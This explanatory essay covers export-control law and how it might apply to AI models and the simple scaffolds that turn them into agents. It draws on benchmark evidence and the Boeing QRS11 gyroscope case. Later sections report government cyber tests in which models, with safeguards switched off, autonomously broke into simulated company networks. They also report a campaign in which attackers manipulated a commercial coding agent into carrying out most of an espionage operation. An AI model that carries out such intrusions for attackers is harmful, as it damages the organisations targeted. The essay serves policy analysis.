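# Export Control Rules and AI Models That Simple Software Turns into Agents

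## Export controls and AI agents: the basic ideas

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. They cover weapons as well as items with both civil and military uses, known as dual-use items, such as lasers, navigation equipment, nuclear materials and some kinds of software. In recent years governments have begun to ask how these laws apply to artificial intelligence, particularly large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

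A large language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Regulators can have a model tested with questions, record how much computing went into its training and compare its scores with those of other models. A language model alone only turns input into text. Before it can edit files or run programs over many steps, somebody has to add ordinary software that sends the model a prompt, carries out the actions its reply requests and sends back the results. This software is called a scaffold (also a harness or a wrapper), and a model together with a scaffold is an agent. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *How coding agents work* that a simple scaffold takes a few dozen lines of code. Regulators can therefore examine the model, but much of the danger lies in the agent, and almost any programmer can write the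 scaffold, possibly in another country and long after the model has arrived there.

For decades, regulators have dealt with goods, mostly parts and materials, that do no harm until a buyer combines them with something else.

### How an export control works

A frequency changer sets the speed of an electric motor by changing the frequency of its current. Textile mills use them, and so do plants that enrich uranium by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. When a manufacturer sells one to a mill abroad, the device is the item and the manufacturer is the exporter. The destination is the country where the device will finally stay, whatever ports it passes through. The mill is the end user, and spinning yarn is the end use. A licence is the government's permission for the sale.

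The European Union's dual-use regulation defines an exporter more broadly for software. Anyone who decides to send software out of the EU electronically, or to make it available in electronic form to people outside the EU, is an exporter (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*).

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US export rules for dual-use items. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a person needs no licence unless the regulations expressly require one. To find out whether they do, an exporter works through five questions in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The last question covers people who finance or ship goods for a weapons project without building anything themselves. Exporters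 may classify their own products or ask BIS to do it, but an exporter who misclassifies a product still needs any licence that the correct classification requires.

Export licences vary in how much they cover. In the EU, an individual authorisation covers one exporter and one end user for up to two years, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal site. A global authorisation can cover several countries and customers, and general authorisations let exporters who meet set conditions export to certain destinations, such as Japan or Canada. Applicants must tell the authority who the end user is, where the item is going and what it is for. Exporters must keep records for five years.

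### Three triggers for a licence

A licence requirement can start from the item, from the user or from the use.

Export controls most commonly start with a control list. The EU's list (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) covers frequency changers for centrifuge plants if they deliver 600 hertz or more and hold the frequency to better than 0.2 per cent. The same entry covers centrifuge rotor tubes with walls no thicker than 12 millimetres and diameters between 75 and 650 millimetres, if the material is strong and light enough. An inspector can check nearly all of these criteria by measurement. The list also requires that the frequency changer be "specially designed or prepared" for centrifuges, which is harder to check because it depends on the designer's intent as well as on what the device can do.

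The American equivalent is the Commerce Control List. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a separate Country Chart has a row for each country and a column for each reason. An X where the two meet means that the exporter needs a licence, unless a written exception applies. Items that fall under the EAR but fit no entry are classed as EAR99, and most of the list's rules do not apply to them.

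An export can be restricted because of who will use the item, even if the item is on no control list. BIS issues denial orders against people who have lost their export privileges, and it keeps an Entity List of organisations that sellers may not supply without a licence. These rules apply to items subject to the EAR in general, so even a desk lamp can need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List.

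Export rules also restrict items because of their intended use. The EAR prohibit knowingly exporting an item for an end use that the regulations bar. The EU regulation requires a licence for an unlisted dual-use item once the authorities tell the exporter that it is or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for missiles that could carry them, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such an intended use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also act when an exporter only suspects such a use. Lawyers call these rules catch-all controls, and they spread after Iraq's weapons purchases showed the limits of control lists.

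The triggers require very different information. A list can control a dangerous item without anyone knowing the buyer's plans, as long as someone can describe the item in advance. Controls on users and uses don't require that description, but they depend on facts about the buyer that the exporter may not have. A list entry can describe an AI model, though it can hardly describe whatever a customer will later attach to it. A use control can cover the finished agent, but only if someone finds out what the agent is for.

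Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI has examined how existing control lists apply to AI models, which do not fit the lists' categories neatly. A model may count as software, which is covered if the lists name it or if it is "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. It may also count as technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, which is covered only if a controlled item needs it to reach the controlled performance. A targeting model trained on labelled military images could plausibly meet either test, since the choice of data is evidence of its purpose. Brockmann notes that many arms makers do curate their own data, which helps the authorities. An off-the-shelf, general-purpose model provides no such evidence, and Brockmann argues that controlling every transfer of such models would seriously disrupt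 AI development and trade. Enforcement is also harder because models usually travel as files, so customs officers have no physical shipment to inspect and investigators have to rely on audits and digital forensics.

### The main regimes

Most national lists descend from informal groups of governments that agree on what to control. The groups themselves grant no licences. BIS's *Multilateral Export Control Regimes* describes four, including a Nuclear Suppliers Group of 48 countries. The ones that matter most here, with the two bodies of law that put their lists into force, are these:

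- The Wassenaar Arrangement, which NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* dates to 1995 and puts at 42 states, keeps common lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime, which began with seven members in 1987 and now has 35, aims to limit the spread of missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction.
- The Australia Group, which 42 countries have joined since Iraq's use of chemical weapons prompted its formation in 1985, covers the ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons.
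- The EAR are the United States' binding rules for dual-use items, and they also reach some foreign-made goods with American content.
- EU Regulation 2021/821 sets one dual-use list and one set of rules for the whole Union, while national authorities grant most of the licences.

### Deemed exports and the published exclusion

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, called a "deemed export", to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The rule covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that machines run. Showing someone a design can count as a release, because the term includes any inspection that reveals the technology. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent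 residents or people with protected status, such as refugees. A laboratory can therefore need a licence to discuss technology with an engineer it employs on a temporary visa, even in its own building.

Unclassified technology or software is generally not subject to the EAR once its owner has published it, meaning made it available to the public with no restriction on passing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough, under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule. The two exceptions are certain encryption software, which stays controlled unless it meets extra conditions, and files for making a firearm that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A firearm file is harmless until someone combines it with a common machine, so the drafters controlled the file in its ready-to-use form. BIS also bars Americans from knowingly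 supporting nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons projects, even with items outside the EAR, such as published software.

### How a scaffold works

In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. A tool here is a function in a program, such as one that looks up the weather, searches the web or runs a command.

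Willison's guide to coding agents uses the example of a question about the weather in San Francisco. The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing the user's question, a note that a weather tool exists and the exact format for requesting it. The model has no weather data, but it can follow the format, so it replies with a short line of text containing the names of the tool and the city. The scaffold searches the reply for that pattern, extracts the two names and calls the weather function, as any program might. The function returns "61 degrees, partly cloudy". The scaffold adds this to the end of the conversation and sends the full conversation to the model again. This time the model replies with an ordinary sentence for the user and no tool request, so the loop ends.

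In simplified code:

```
history = [instructions, tool_descriptions, task]
for step in range(max_steps):
    reply = model(history)         # the model's only part
    history.append(reply)
    call = find_tool_call(reply)
    if call is None:               # no request: finished
        break
    result = run(call)             # ordinary software acts
    history.append(result)
print(reply)
```

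The model runs only in the third line. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, likewise explains that the model only emits a structured request, which other code carries out. The model supplies the content of each step: which tool to use, with what input, what follows from the result, and whether the task is complete. The loop supplies the means of acting. It also supplies memory, because a language model retains nothing between calls and the scaffold has to resend the history every time.

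This is harmless with a weather tool, but with a tool that runs commands on a computer, the same ten lines can read, change or delete anything the user's account can reach. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes a real case in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model first requests a command that prints the file. Codex runs it and appends the text to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message that it has added the diagram. The main product of the exchange is the altered file on the user's machine rather than the closing message.

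Commercial scaffolds do more than this. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so Codex replaces a long history with a shorter version when it passes a threshold. Codex also runs its own command tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks that commands can touch, and tells the model when to ask the user for permission. The sandbox does not cover tools that a user adds from elsewhere. Because the sandbox and the permission instructions are part of the scaffold, someone who writes a new loop can leave them out.

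Nobody has to write a scaffold from scratch. The team behind SWE-bench, a test built from software repair tasks, gives away *mini-swe-agent*, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. The team uses it to compare models on equal terms, giving each one a command line and running it in a simple loop. Writing a scaffold is plainly not an obstacle, though how much one adds to a model's abilities has to be measured.

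The scaffold and the model can also come from different suppliers. Codex works with any service that follows the same technical interface, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes it as model-agnostic. A user can keep the scaffold and change the model by editing a settings file, so an export authority cannot reliably identify one from the other.

### Three ways a model reaches a user

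Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Users run these open-weight models on their own hardware and choose the scaffold, and the developer sees neither the scaffold nor the task. If the weights count as software or technology and the developer posts them without restriction, the exclusion for published material would ordinarily take them outside the EAR. Sending unpublished weights to a customer abroad is much closer to a traditional export, because a specific file leaves the country for a specific recipient.

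Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. The customer's scaffold sends prompts to a closed-weight model and receives replies, but the weights never leave the developer's servers, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or an exchange of them in speech or writing. A customer who reads a model's answers does not obviously get either from the model itself. The EU's phrase about making software available electronically might cover more. The developer has far more control than it would over a downloaded model. It can close an account, and it can see a good part of what the agent is doing because the scaffold resends the history, including tool results, though Bolin mentions customers who have arranged for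 OpenAI not to retain their data.

The last route is a finished agent product, with the scaffold and model supplied by one company. OpenAI's Codex, for example, is available as a program for the user's own computer, a cloud service and a code editor extension. A regulator can test such a product as a whole, with its tools and limits in place, which is impossible when the customer assembles the agent later. But OpenAI publishes the Codex program's source code, so a user can still alter the loop or connect it to another company's model. The weights of the OpenAI model it normally calls stay on OpenAI's servers.

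## How much a scaffold adds to a model: the measured evidence

The ease of writing a scaffold matters to export control only if scaffolds make models much more capable. Researchers can measure a scaffold's effect by running one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks, and the model's contribution by running several models in one scaffold. Much of the evidence comes from software repair, where a program's tests show whether a repair works. Some of the newer evidence comes from simulated attacks on computer networks.

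### One model in several scaffolds

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest early measurement. It used SWE-bench, which then had 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python packages. Each task describes a real problem with a package, and the model succeeds if all the relevant tests pass after its fix.

In the simplest set-up, a search program picked out the files that best matched the description, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote a repair in one answer, without running anything. It solved 1.31 per cent of the tasks. The same model solved 12.47 per cent, more than nine times as many, in a scaffold called SWE-agent that the researchers had built. They did not change its weights. (Their introduction starts from a higher baseline of 3.8 per cent, but a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, achieved that score.)

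SWE-agent gave the model tools designed for its weaknesses. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, and an editor checked each change for errors and rejected invalid ones. The scaffold also shortened older results to one line each to save space in the model's limited input. The researchers removed or altered these features one by one on a smaller set of 300 tasks. Removing the editor lowered the score from 18.0 to 10.3 per cent, and showing whole files lowered it to 12.7. A search tool that presented matches one at a time, as many text editors made for people do, lowered it to 12.0 per cent, which was worse than having no special search tool (15.7). The model tended to look through every match until it used up its budget or input space.

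The 300-task set also makes it possible to separate the value of a basic loop from the value of good design. GPT-4 Turbo's results were:

| Set-up | Tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| File search and a single answer | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Loop with a plain command line, no worked example | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Loop with a plain command line and a worked example | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | $1.67 |

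In 2024, the plain command line with a worked example in the prompt delivered a little over half of the total improvement. Some of that gain reflects higher spending, since a loop calls the model many times and the cost rose more than tenfold. A carefully designed scaffold then raised the score from 11 to 18 per cent. Spending explains much less of this second gain, because the two set-ups cost nearly the same.

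SWE-agent also helped a model it was not built for, raising Claude 3 Opus's score from 3.79 to 10.46 per cent on the full test. Yang and colleagues tried several weaker models too, including the open-weight Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, and found that they performed poorly as agents even with SWE-agent. Llama 3 could take in only about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at once, too few for a long exchange with a computer.

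### Compute-equivalent gain

An improvement of eleven points on one test is hard to compare with an improvement on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing used in training to get the same improvement without the added technique. Let P(C) be the score of a plain model whose training took C arithmetic operations, and let P*(C) be the score of the same model with, say, a scaffold. The compute-equivalent gain is the number k for which

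P(k × C) = P*(C)

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 30 per cent alone and 45 per cent in a scaffold. If a model of the same type would need 5 × 10²⁴ training operations to score 45 per cent without a scaffold, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to published work on five types of technique: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating extra training data. Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Any additional training a technique required typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and their figures cover all five types of technique, not just scaffolds. They also warned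 that such techniques may be hard to govern because many people can apply them to a leading model.

Compute-equivalent gain can measure what a scaffold adds to a plain model only on tasks the model could in principle do better with more training, such as answering exam questions. A plain model cannot break into a network however long it is trained, because nothing carries out its commands. Tasks like this require a scaffold, so compute-equivalent gain can only compare one scaffold with another.

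*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that larger training runs and better algorithms together were equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than ten each year, and that improvements made after training raised the figure to more than thirty. On those estimates, everything done to a model after its main training, including scaffolds, contributed roughly a factor of three a year, which is substantial but well below the contribution of training itself.

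### A hundred lines of Python

SWE-agent's designers later built *mini-swe-agent* to find out how much of the original they could remove. Its short core and the 100 lines that connect it to a model and a computer fit on a few printed pages. In July 2025 SWE-bench announced that mini-swe-agent had scored 65 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened. Anthropic had reported 70 per cent for the same model with a scaffold it did not publish. If the two figures are comparable, Anthropic's scaffold added five percentage points more than mini-swe-agent did.

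When the team switched the model in *mini-swe-agent*, a small, general scaffold, to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the score rose nine points to 74 per cent. These scores cannot be compared directly with the 12.47 per cent of 2024, because the screened set of tasks differs from the full set. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo with an elaborate scaffold failed on the great majority of tasks, while newer models with a minimal one succeed on most of them.

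*mini-swe-agent*'s developers report that their small scaffold performs better when it switches at random between OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 during a task. The switching takes very little code, and a regulator who tested each company's model separately would miss the improvement.

### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has made the most direct recent comparison of scaffolds. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an agent completes in about half of its attempts. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct runs the model in a plain loop. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model advise on strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. It then carries out only the highest-rated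 action.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a test of whether these scaffolds undersold the models, as some readers suspected given the effort companies have put into commercial products. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in both ReAct and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and GPT-5 ran in both Triframe and OpenAI's Codex. The researcher resampled the results at random many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent, so if anything it did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

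METR checked some of the ways its test could have been unfair to the commercial products. The researcher read the records of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done unusually badly, and rescored answers that the marking software had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. Raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. A better explanation may be that companies design these products for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although the test had no user.

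METR used the ordinary GPT-5, not GPT-5-Codex, which might suit the Codex scaffold better. The researcher doubted that switching to GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would matter a lot for export control. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon of successive models has doubled about every 196 days, so a scaffold that doubled it would be equal to over six months of progress in models. A government trying to keep a rival half a year behind could lose its whole lead. METR found no sign of a gain that large, but its test could not rule out all smaller gains.

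### Is the scaffold's share shrinking?

The advantage of sophisticated scaffolds over simple ones has probably shrunk, though the evidence comes from three different tests. A well-designed scaffold beat a plain loop by seven points in 2024, and a developer's private scaffold beat a 100-line one by five points in 2025. In 2026, METR detected no advantage for commercial scaffolds. Its earlier checks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had found no major improvement.

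Changes in training may explain this. Developers trained the models of 2024 mainly to hold conversations, so a scaffold had to make up for their weakness with files and commands. Developers now train models specifically to work as programming agents, and the models learn during training much of the skill that Yang and colleagues built into SWE-agent.

The plain loop is as necessary as ever, but elaborate scaffolds add less than they used to. This makes regulation harder. A government might have tried to control elaborate scaffolds, since they take work and expertise to build, but a plain loop is too short and too common to control.

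### The effect of spending more on computing

Running an agent for longer can improve its results even with the same model and scaffold, because it has more chances to recover from mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied this with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models succeed more often at cyber tasks when testers allow them more tokens. AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, found that higher token limits also affect how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast the leading models seem to be improving.

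The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the institute's study covered seven benchmarks and that larger computing budgets raised success rates by up to 25 per cent. Gains were particularly large in cybersecurity and software development, and newer models benefited most. In METR's test of Opus 4.5, however, quadrupling the budget made almost no difference. Testers therefore have to check whether extra computing helps a particular model on a particular task.

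Better models still do more with the same budget. In spring 2026, AISI gave models budgets of up to 100 million tokens to attempt The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

### The December 2026 network test

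AISI then built harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The designers had planted a weak route for the model to find in earlier simulations, but not in Zero Energy.

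On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

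The conditions favoured the attacker in some ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so members of the public would not get the same results from the released product. The network had automated defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The network was also smaller than most companies'. But the models had no internet access, and AISI regards the results as a minimum for what they can do.

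Both Astra models tested their own hypotheses about the network and built or repaired the tools they needed, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before. In 2024, Yang and colleagues had to design an editor and a search command by hand so that a model could repair software. A model that can write its own tools needs little from its scaffold beyond access to a computer and a way to keep working.

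The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models also suggests that the new ability comes mainly from the model. AISI acknowledges, however, that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump in separate tests. In a set of challenges that uses real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the easier challenges, and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

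### A real espionage campaign

Tests of this sort don't show whether attackers would use agents in practice, but Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that did. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers manipulated Claude Code into carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

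The attackers used an ordinary commercial agent that Anthropic sells to programmers. They did not have to train a model or obtain weights, so a rule that covered only the export of weights would not have applied to them. The case cannot show how much the scaffold contributed, since nobody ran the same operation without it and the figures come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers misused. It also does not show what amateurs could do, because a state-sponsored group has its own expertise. Keeping the weights on its own servers let Anthropic detect the campaign and cut it off, which it could not have done if the group had been running a downloaded model.

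### What a regulator could control

The measurements support controls on models more than controls on scaffolds. With similar simple scaffolds, changing the model has repeatedly taken agents from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time. In 2024, a better scaffold multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score but still left most tasks unsolved, and recent comparisons of scaffolds have found much smaller effects. Models are also far harder to reproduce than a simple scaffold, which can be a hundred lines of Python.

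Controls on the best models may still provide only a limited delay. In mid-2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed-weight models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match more recent jumps, such as Mythos Preview's. If open-weight models take longer to catch up, controls on closed-weight models would provide a longer delay.

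A regulator also has to decide how to identify dangerous models. A threshold on training compute is easy to write into a rule, but it can miss some of them. Suppose a rule covers models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. With techniques that provide a compute-equivalent gain of five, a model that took only 2 × 10²⁴ could perform as well on the relevant tasks as a plain model at the threshold, and the rule would not cover it. Testing is more reliable, provided that the testers use a competent scaffold and a generous budget, because a test of the plain model would have shown nothing about its ability to break into Zero Energy.

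Controls on scaffolds look weakest. *mini-swe-agent* is already public, and anyone who lost access to it could write a substitute. A rule might still cover a specialised tool that gives an agent an unusual ability, but this is even less promising because the Astra models tend to build their own tools.

Spending on computing offers some leverage, mainly over closed-weight models, whose developers count every token and can limit accounts or investigate suspicious ones. At $168 a run, price alone will not stop anyone, and a bill of that size would be hard to notice among those of business customers. The spending is easier to notice when someone attacks hundreds of targets at once.

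Licensing officers can test a model only with the scaffolds and budgets available at the time, but a buyer can keep the weights for years and add whatever is developed later. A sensible licence decision for weights that leave the developer's control would therefore include a margin for later improvement. Davidson and colleagues' estimates suggest that a margin equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute would be modest.

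## Missile parts in civil aircraft: how component rules work

Missile controls already allow for changes a buyer might make after delivery. A drone's owner can reduce its fuel to carry a heavier load, so the governments in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) agreed to consider what a vehicle could do as well as what its seller advertises. Their component rules cover when a part makes a whole product sensitive and when a sensitive product makes its parts sensitive.

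### Range and payload

The regime's control list, MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), has two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets. The policy for these exports is a "strong presumption of denial", according to an introduction to the regime's handbook on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Category II, which governments have more freedom to approve, covers less sensitive parts and materials, as well as complete systems that can fly 300 km with a smaller load.

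The threshold depends on what a vehicle can do, whatever its purpose. Rockets that launch satellites fall into Category I because, as the MTCR notes, their technology is virtually identical to that of ballistic missiles. A large reconnaissance drone is also in Category I, even if it has never carried a weapon. Its cameras and recorders count towards the 500 kg because payload means everything on board that does not keep the vehicle flying. Each government decides whether the sale of a large drone overcomes the presumption of denial.

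A drone's range is defined as the distance it could fly one way with full tanks, in still air and at its most economical speed and height. The definition ignores operating restrictions and the reach of the radio link, so a manufacturer cannot keep a drone out of Category I by promising short flights or fitting a weak radio. A drone that loses contact with its operator after 150 km can still have a range of 1,000 km.

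When governments review an export application, the annex also requires them to consider how much range the buyer could trade for payload. Suppose a company sells a drone that carries 350 kg for 900 km on 300 kg of fuel, burning one kilogram every 3 km. Its advertised payload is well below 500 kg. But the buyer could replace 150 kg of fuel with 150 kg of payload without changing the take-off weight. The drone could then carry 500 kg for 450 km on the remaining fuel, giving it a Category I capability.

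More generally, let L be the total weight of fuel and payload that a drone can lift, and let b be the fuel it burns per kilometre. Its range with payload P is

R(P) = (L − P) / b

The drone reaches the threshold if R(500) is at least 300, so L must be at least 500 + 300b. In the example, L is 650 and b is one third, so L exceeds the required 600 kg by 50 kg. Another drone with the same fuel consumption might carry the same 350 kg payload for only 450 km. That distance takes 150 kg of fuel, so L is 500, and the drone could carry no fuel with a 500 kg payload. It stays in Category II, even though its brochure lists the same payload as the first drone's. A real assessment is more complicated, because fuel consumption changes with weight and a heavy load has to fit inside the airframe.

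The principle is to judge an item by its best achievable configuration. This works for drones because physics limits the possible configurations and engineers can calculate those limits before the sale. Nobody can yet calculate in advance how well an AI model will perform with the best scaffold someone might write for it.

### Parts that a buyer adds later

A few entries in the annex cover equipment that still lacks an important part. One covers centrifuges that test navigation instruments at more than 100 times the force of gravity. It applies to centrifuges designed to take slip rings, which carry power and signals to the spinning platform, even if they have none when exported. Another entry covers flow-forming machines, which can shape rocket motor casings. A machine without computer control can still qualify if the manufacturer's specification shows that a buyer could add it. Inspectors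 can check both conditions on the machine or in its paperwork, without knowing the buyer's plans.

For piloted aircraft, the annex instead controls the means of converting them to fly without a pilot, including software designed or modified for that purpose and the flight controls that make it possible. Many piloted aircraft could carry 500 kg for 300 km if converted, but putting them all in Category I would disrupt ordinary aviation. Controlling the conversion equipment makes sense because it is specialised, while aircraft are common. The reverse is true of AI agents, because scaffolds are common and the best models are scarce.

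The annex also uses several terms for how closely a part must be tied to a missile, and the choice of term can greatly widen or narrow an entry. "Specially designed" is the narrowest and covers only parts with no other function or use. A part "designed or modified" for missiles can have other uses. For example, a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile could also handle corrosive fluids in a factory. "Usable in" is the broadest because it applies regardless of what the designer intended, so any memory circuit built to military specifications is usable in a guidance system.

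### The QRS11 gyroscope chip

The best-known dispute over a missile part in a civil product concerned the QRS11, a chip that measures how fast an object is turning. It was about an inch across. It had no moving parts, according to FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners*. Boeing's jets had three of these chips in an instrument box that showed the pilot the aircraft's yaw, roll and pitch, according to the arms control blog Arms Control Wonk (2005). The instrument backed up the main displays. The chip also helped guide the Maverick missile.

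A chip cost under $2,000 and a jet $60 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Fined Over Export of Products With Military Uses*, so three chips made up about 0.01 per cent of the aircraft's value. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2006) writes that more than 80 per cent of the chips reportedly went into commercial products.

The State Department nevertheless determined in 1993 that the chip was a military item. That placed it under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules for weapons and other defence articles, which are separate from the EAR and generally stricter. Under State's interpretation of the ITAR, the instrument containing the chip was also a military item, and so was the airliner containing the instrument.

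Lawyers call this the see-through rule. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020) quotes the State Department as saying that controls do not "disappear simply because the defense article is integrated into another item". Formally, the part remains controlled, but in practice the rule restricts the whole product, because an airline cannot receive an aircraft without receiving the chips inside it. The rule began as an informal reading of the regulations, but Export Compliance Training Institute's *Navigating the ITAR See-Through Rule* (2025) reports that it is now part of their text, under the title "Integration of Controlled Items".

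Between 2000 and 2003, Boeing exported 94 jets with the chip and no ITAR licence. Nineteen went to China, to which US law bars all exports of defence articles. The State Department told Boeing to stop, but the company continued because its lawyers had advised that the department had no jurisdiction over the aircraft. According to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006), two 737s could leave for China in autumn 2003 only after President George W. Bush signed a last-minute waiver at the request of Boeing's chief executive.

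Boeing argued that an enemy who wanted the chip would not buy a $60 million jet and take it apart. That argument is convincing for a buyer who wants only the chip, but an airline that needs the jet anyway gets the chips at no extra cost. Even so, 19 jets with three chips each would provide only 57 chips, and removing them would disable the jets' backup instruments. Airliners were therefore a poor source of chips for a missile factory, though they could have provided samples to study or copy.

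### The compromise of 2004

The government gave way on the aircraft within months. In January 2004, the State Department made it possible to release the chip from the ITAR once it was part of a backup instrument for civil aircraft. BIS's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004) completed the change in February for one version of the chip. The treatment now depended on the form in which it crossed the border:

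| Export | Treatment from February 2004 |
|---|---|
| Chip on its own | ITAR, in general |
| Chip sent abroad solely for a foreign-made backup instrument | EAR licence for every destination except Canada |
| Backup instrument or airliner containing the chip | EAR, with anti-terrorism controls only |
| Technology for developing or making the chip | ITAR |

The compromise kept strict controls on loose chips and the knowledge of how to make them, which were the exports most useful to a missile maker, but relaxed controls where the chip was hard to extract. The missile regime's annex similarly allows exports of listed gyroscopes as part of a piloted aircraft or in quantities suitable for replacement parts. The annex also has a see-through rule for the most sensitive items, under which a system that contains a Category I item normally becomes Category I too. Unlike the ITAR rule that Boeing faced,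 this rule makes an exception if nobody can separate, remove or duplicate the item.

Boeing still faced penalties for its earlier exports. State accused it of shipping without licences and making false statements on export documents. In March 2006 the company agreed to pay $15 million, out of a possible $43 million, and to accept an outside compliance officer for two years. It also acknowledged State's authority to decide which technologies count as defence articles. The Export Compliance Training Institute reports that Goodrich and L-3 Communications settled over the chip for a further $7 million.

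Manufacturers then asked about putting the chip into other systems. BIS's *Expanded Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2007) extended the lighter treatment to main flight instruments and, for another version of the chip, to autopilots. Two departments needed two rounds of rule-making to deal with a few versions of one part. This would be a slow way to regulate software, which can have a new version every week.

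### The "specially designed" test

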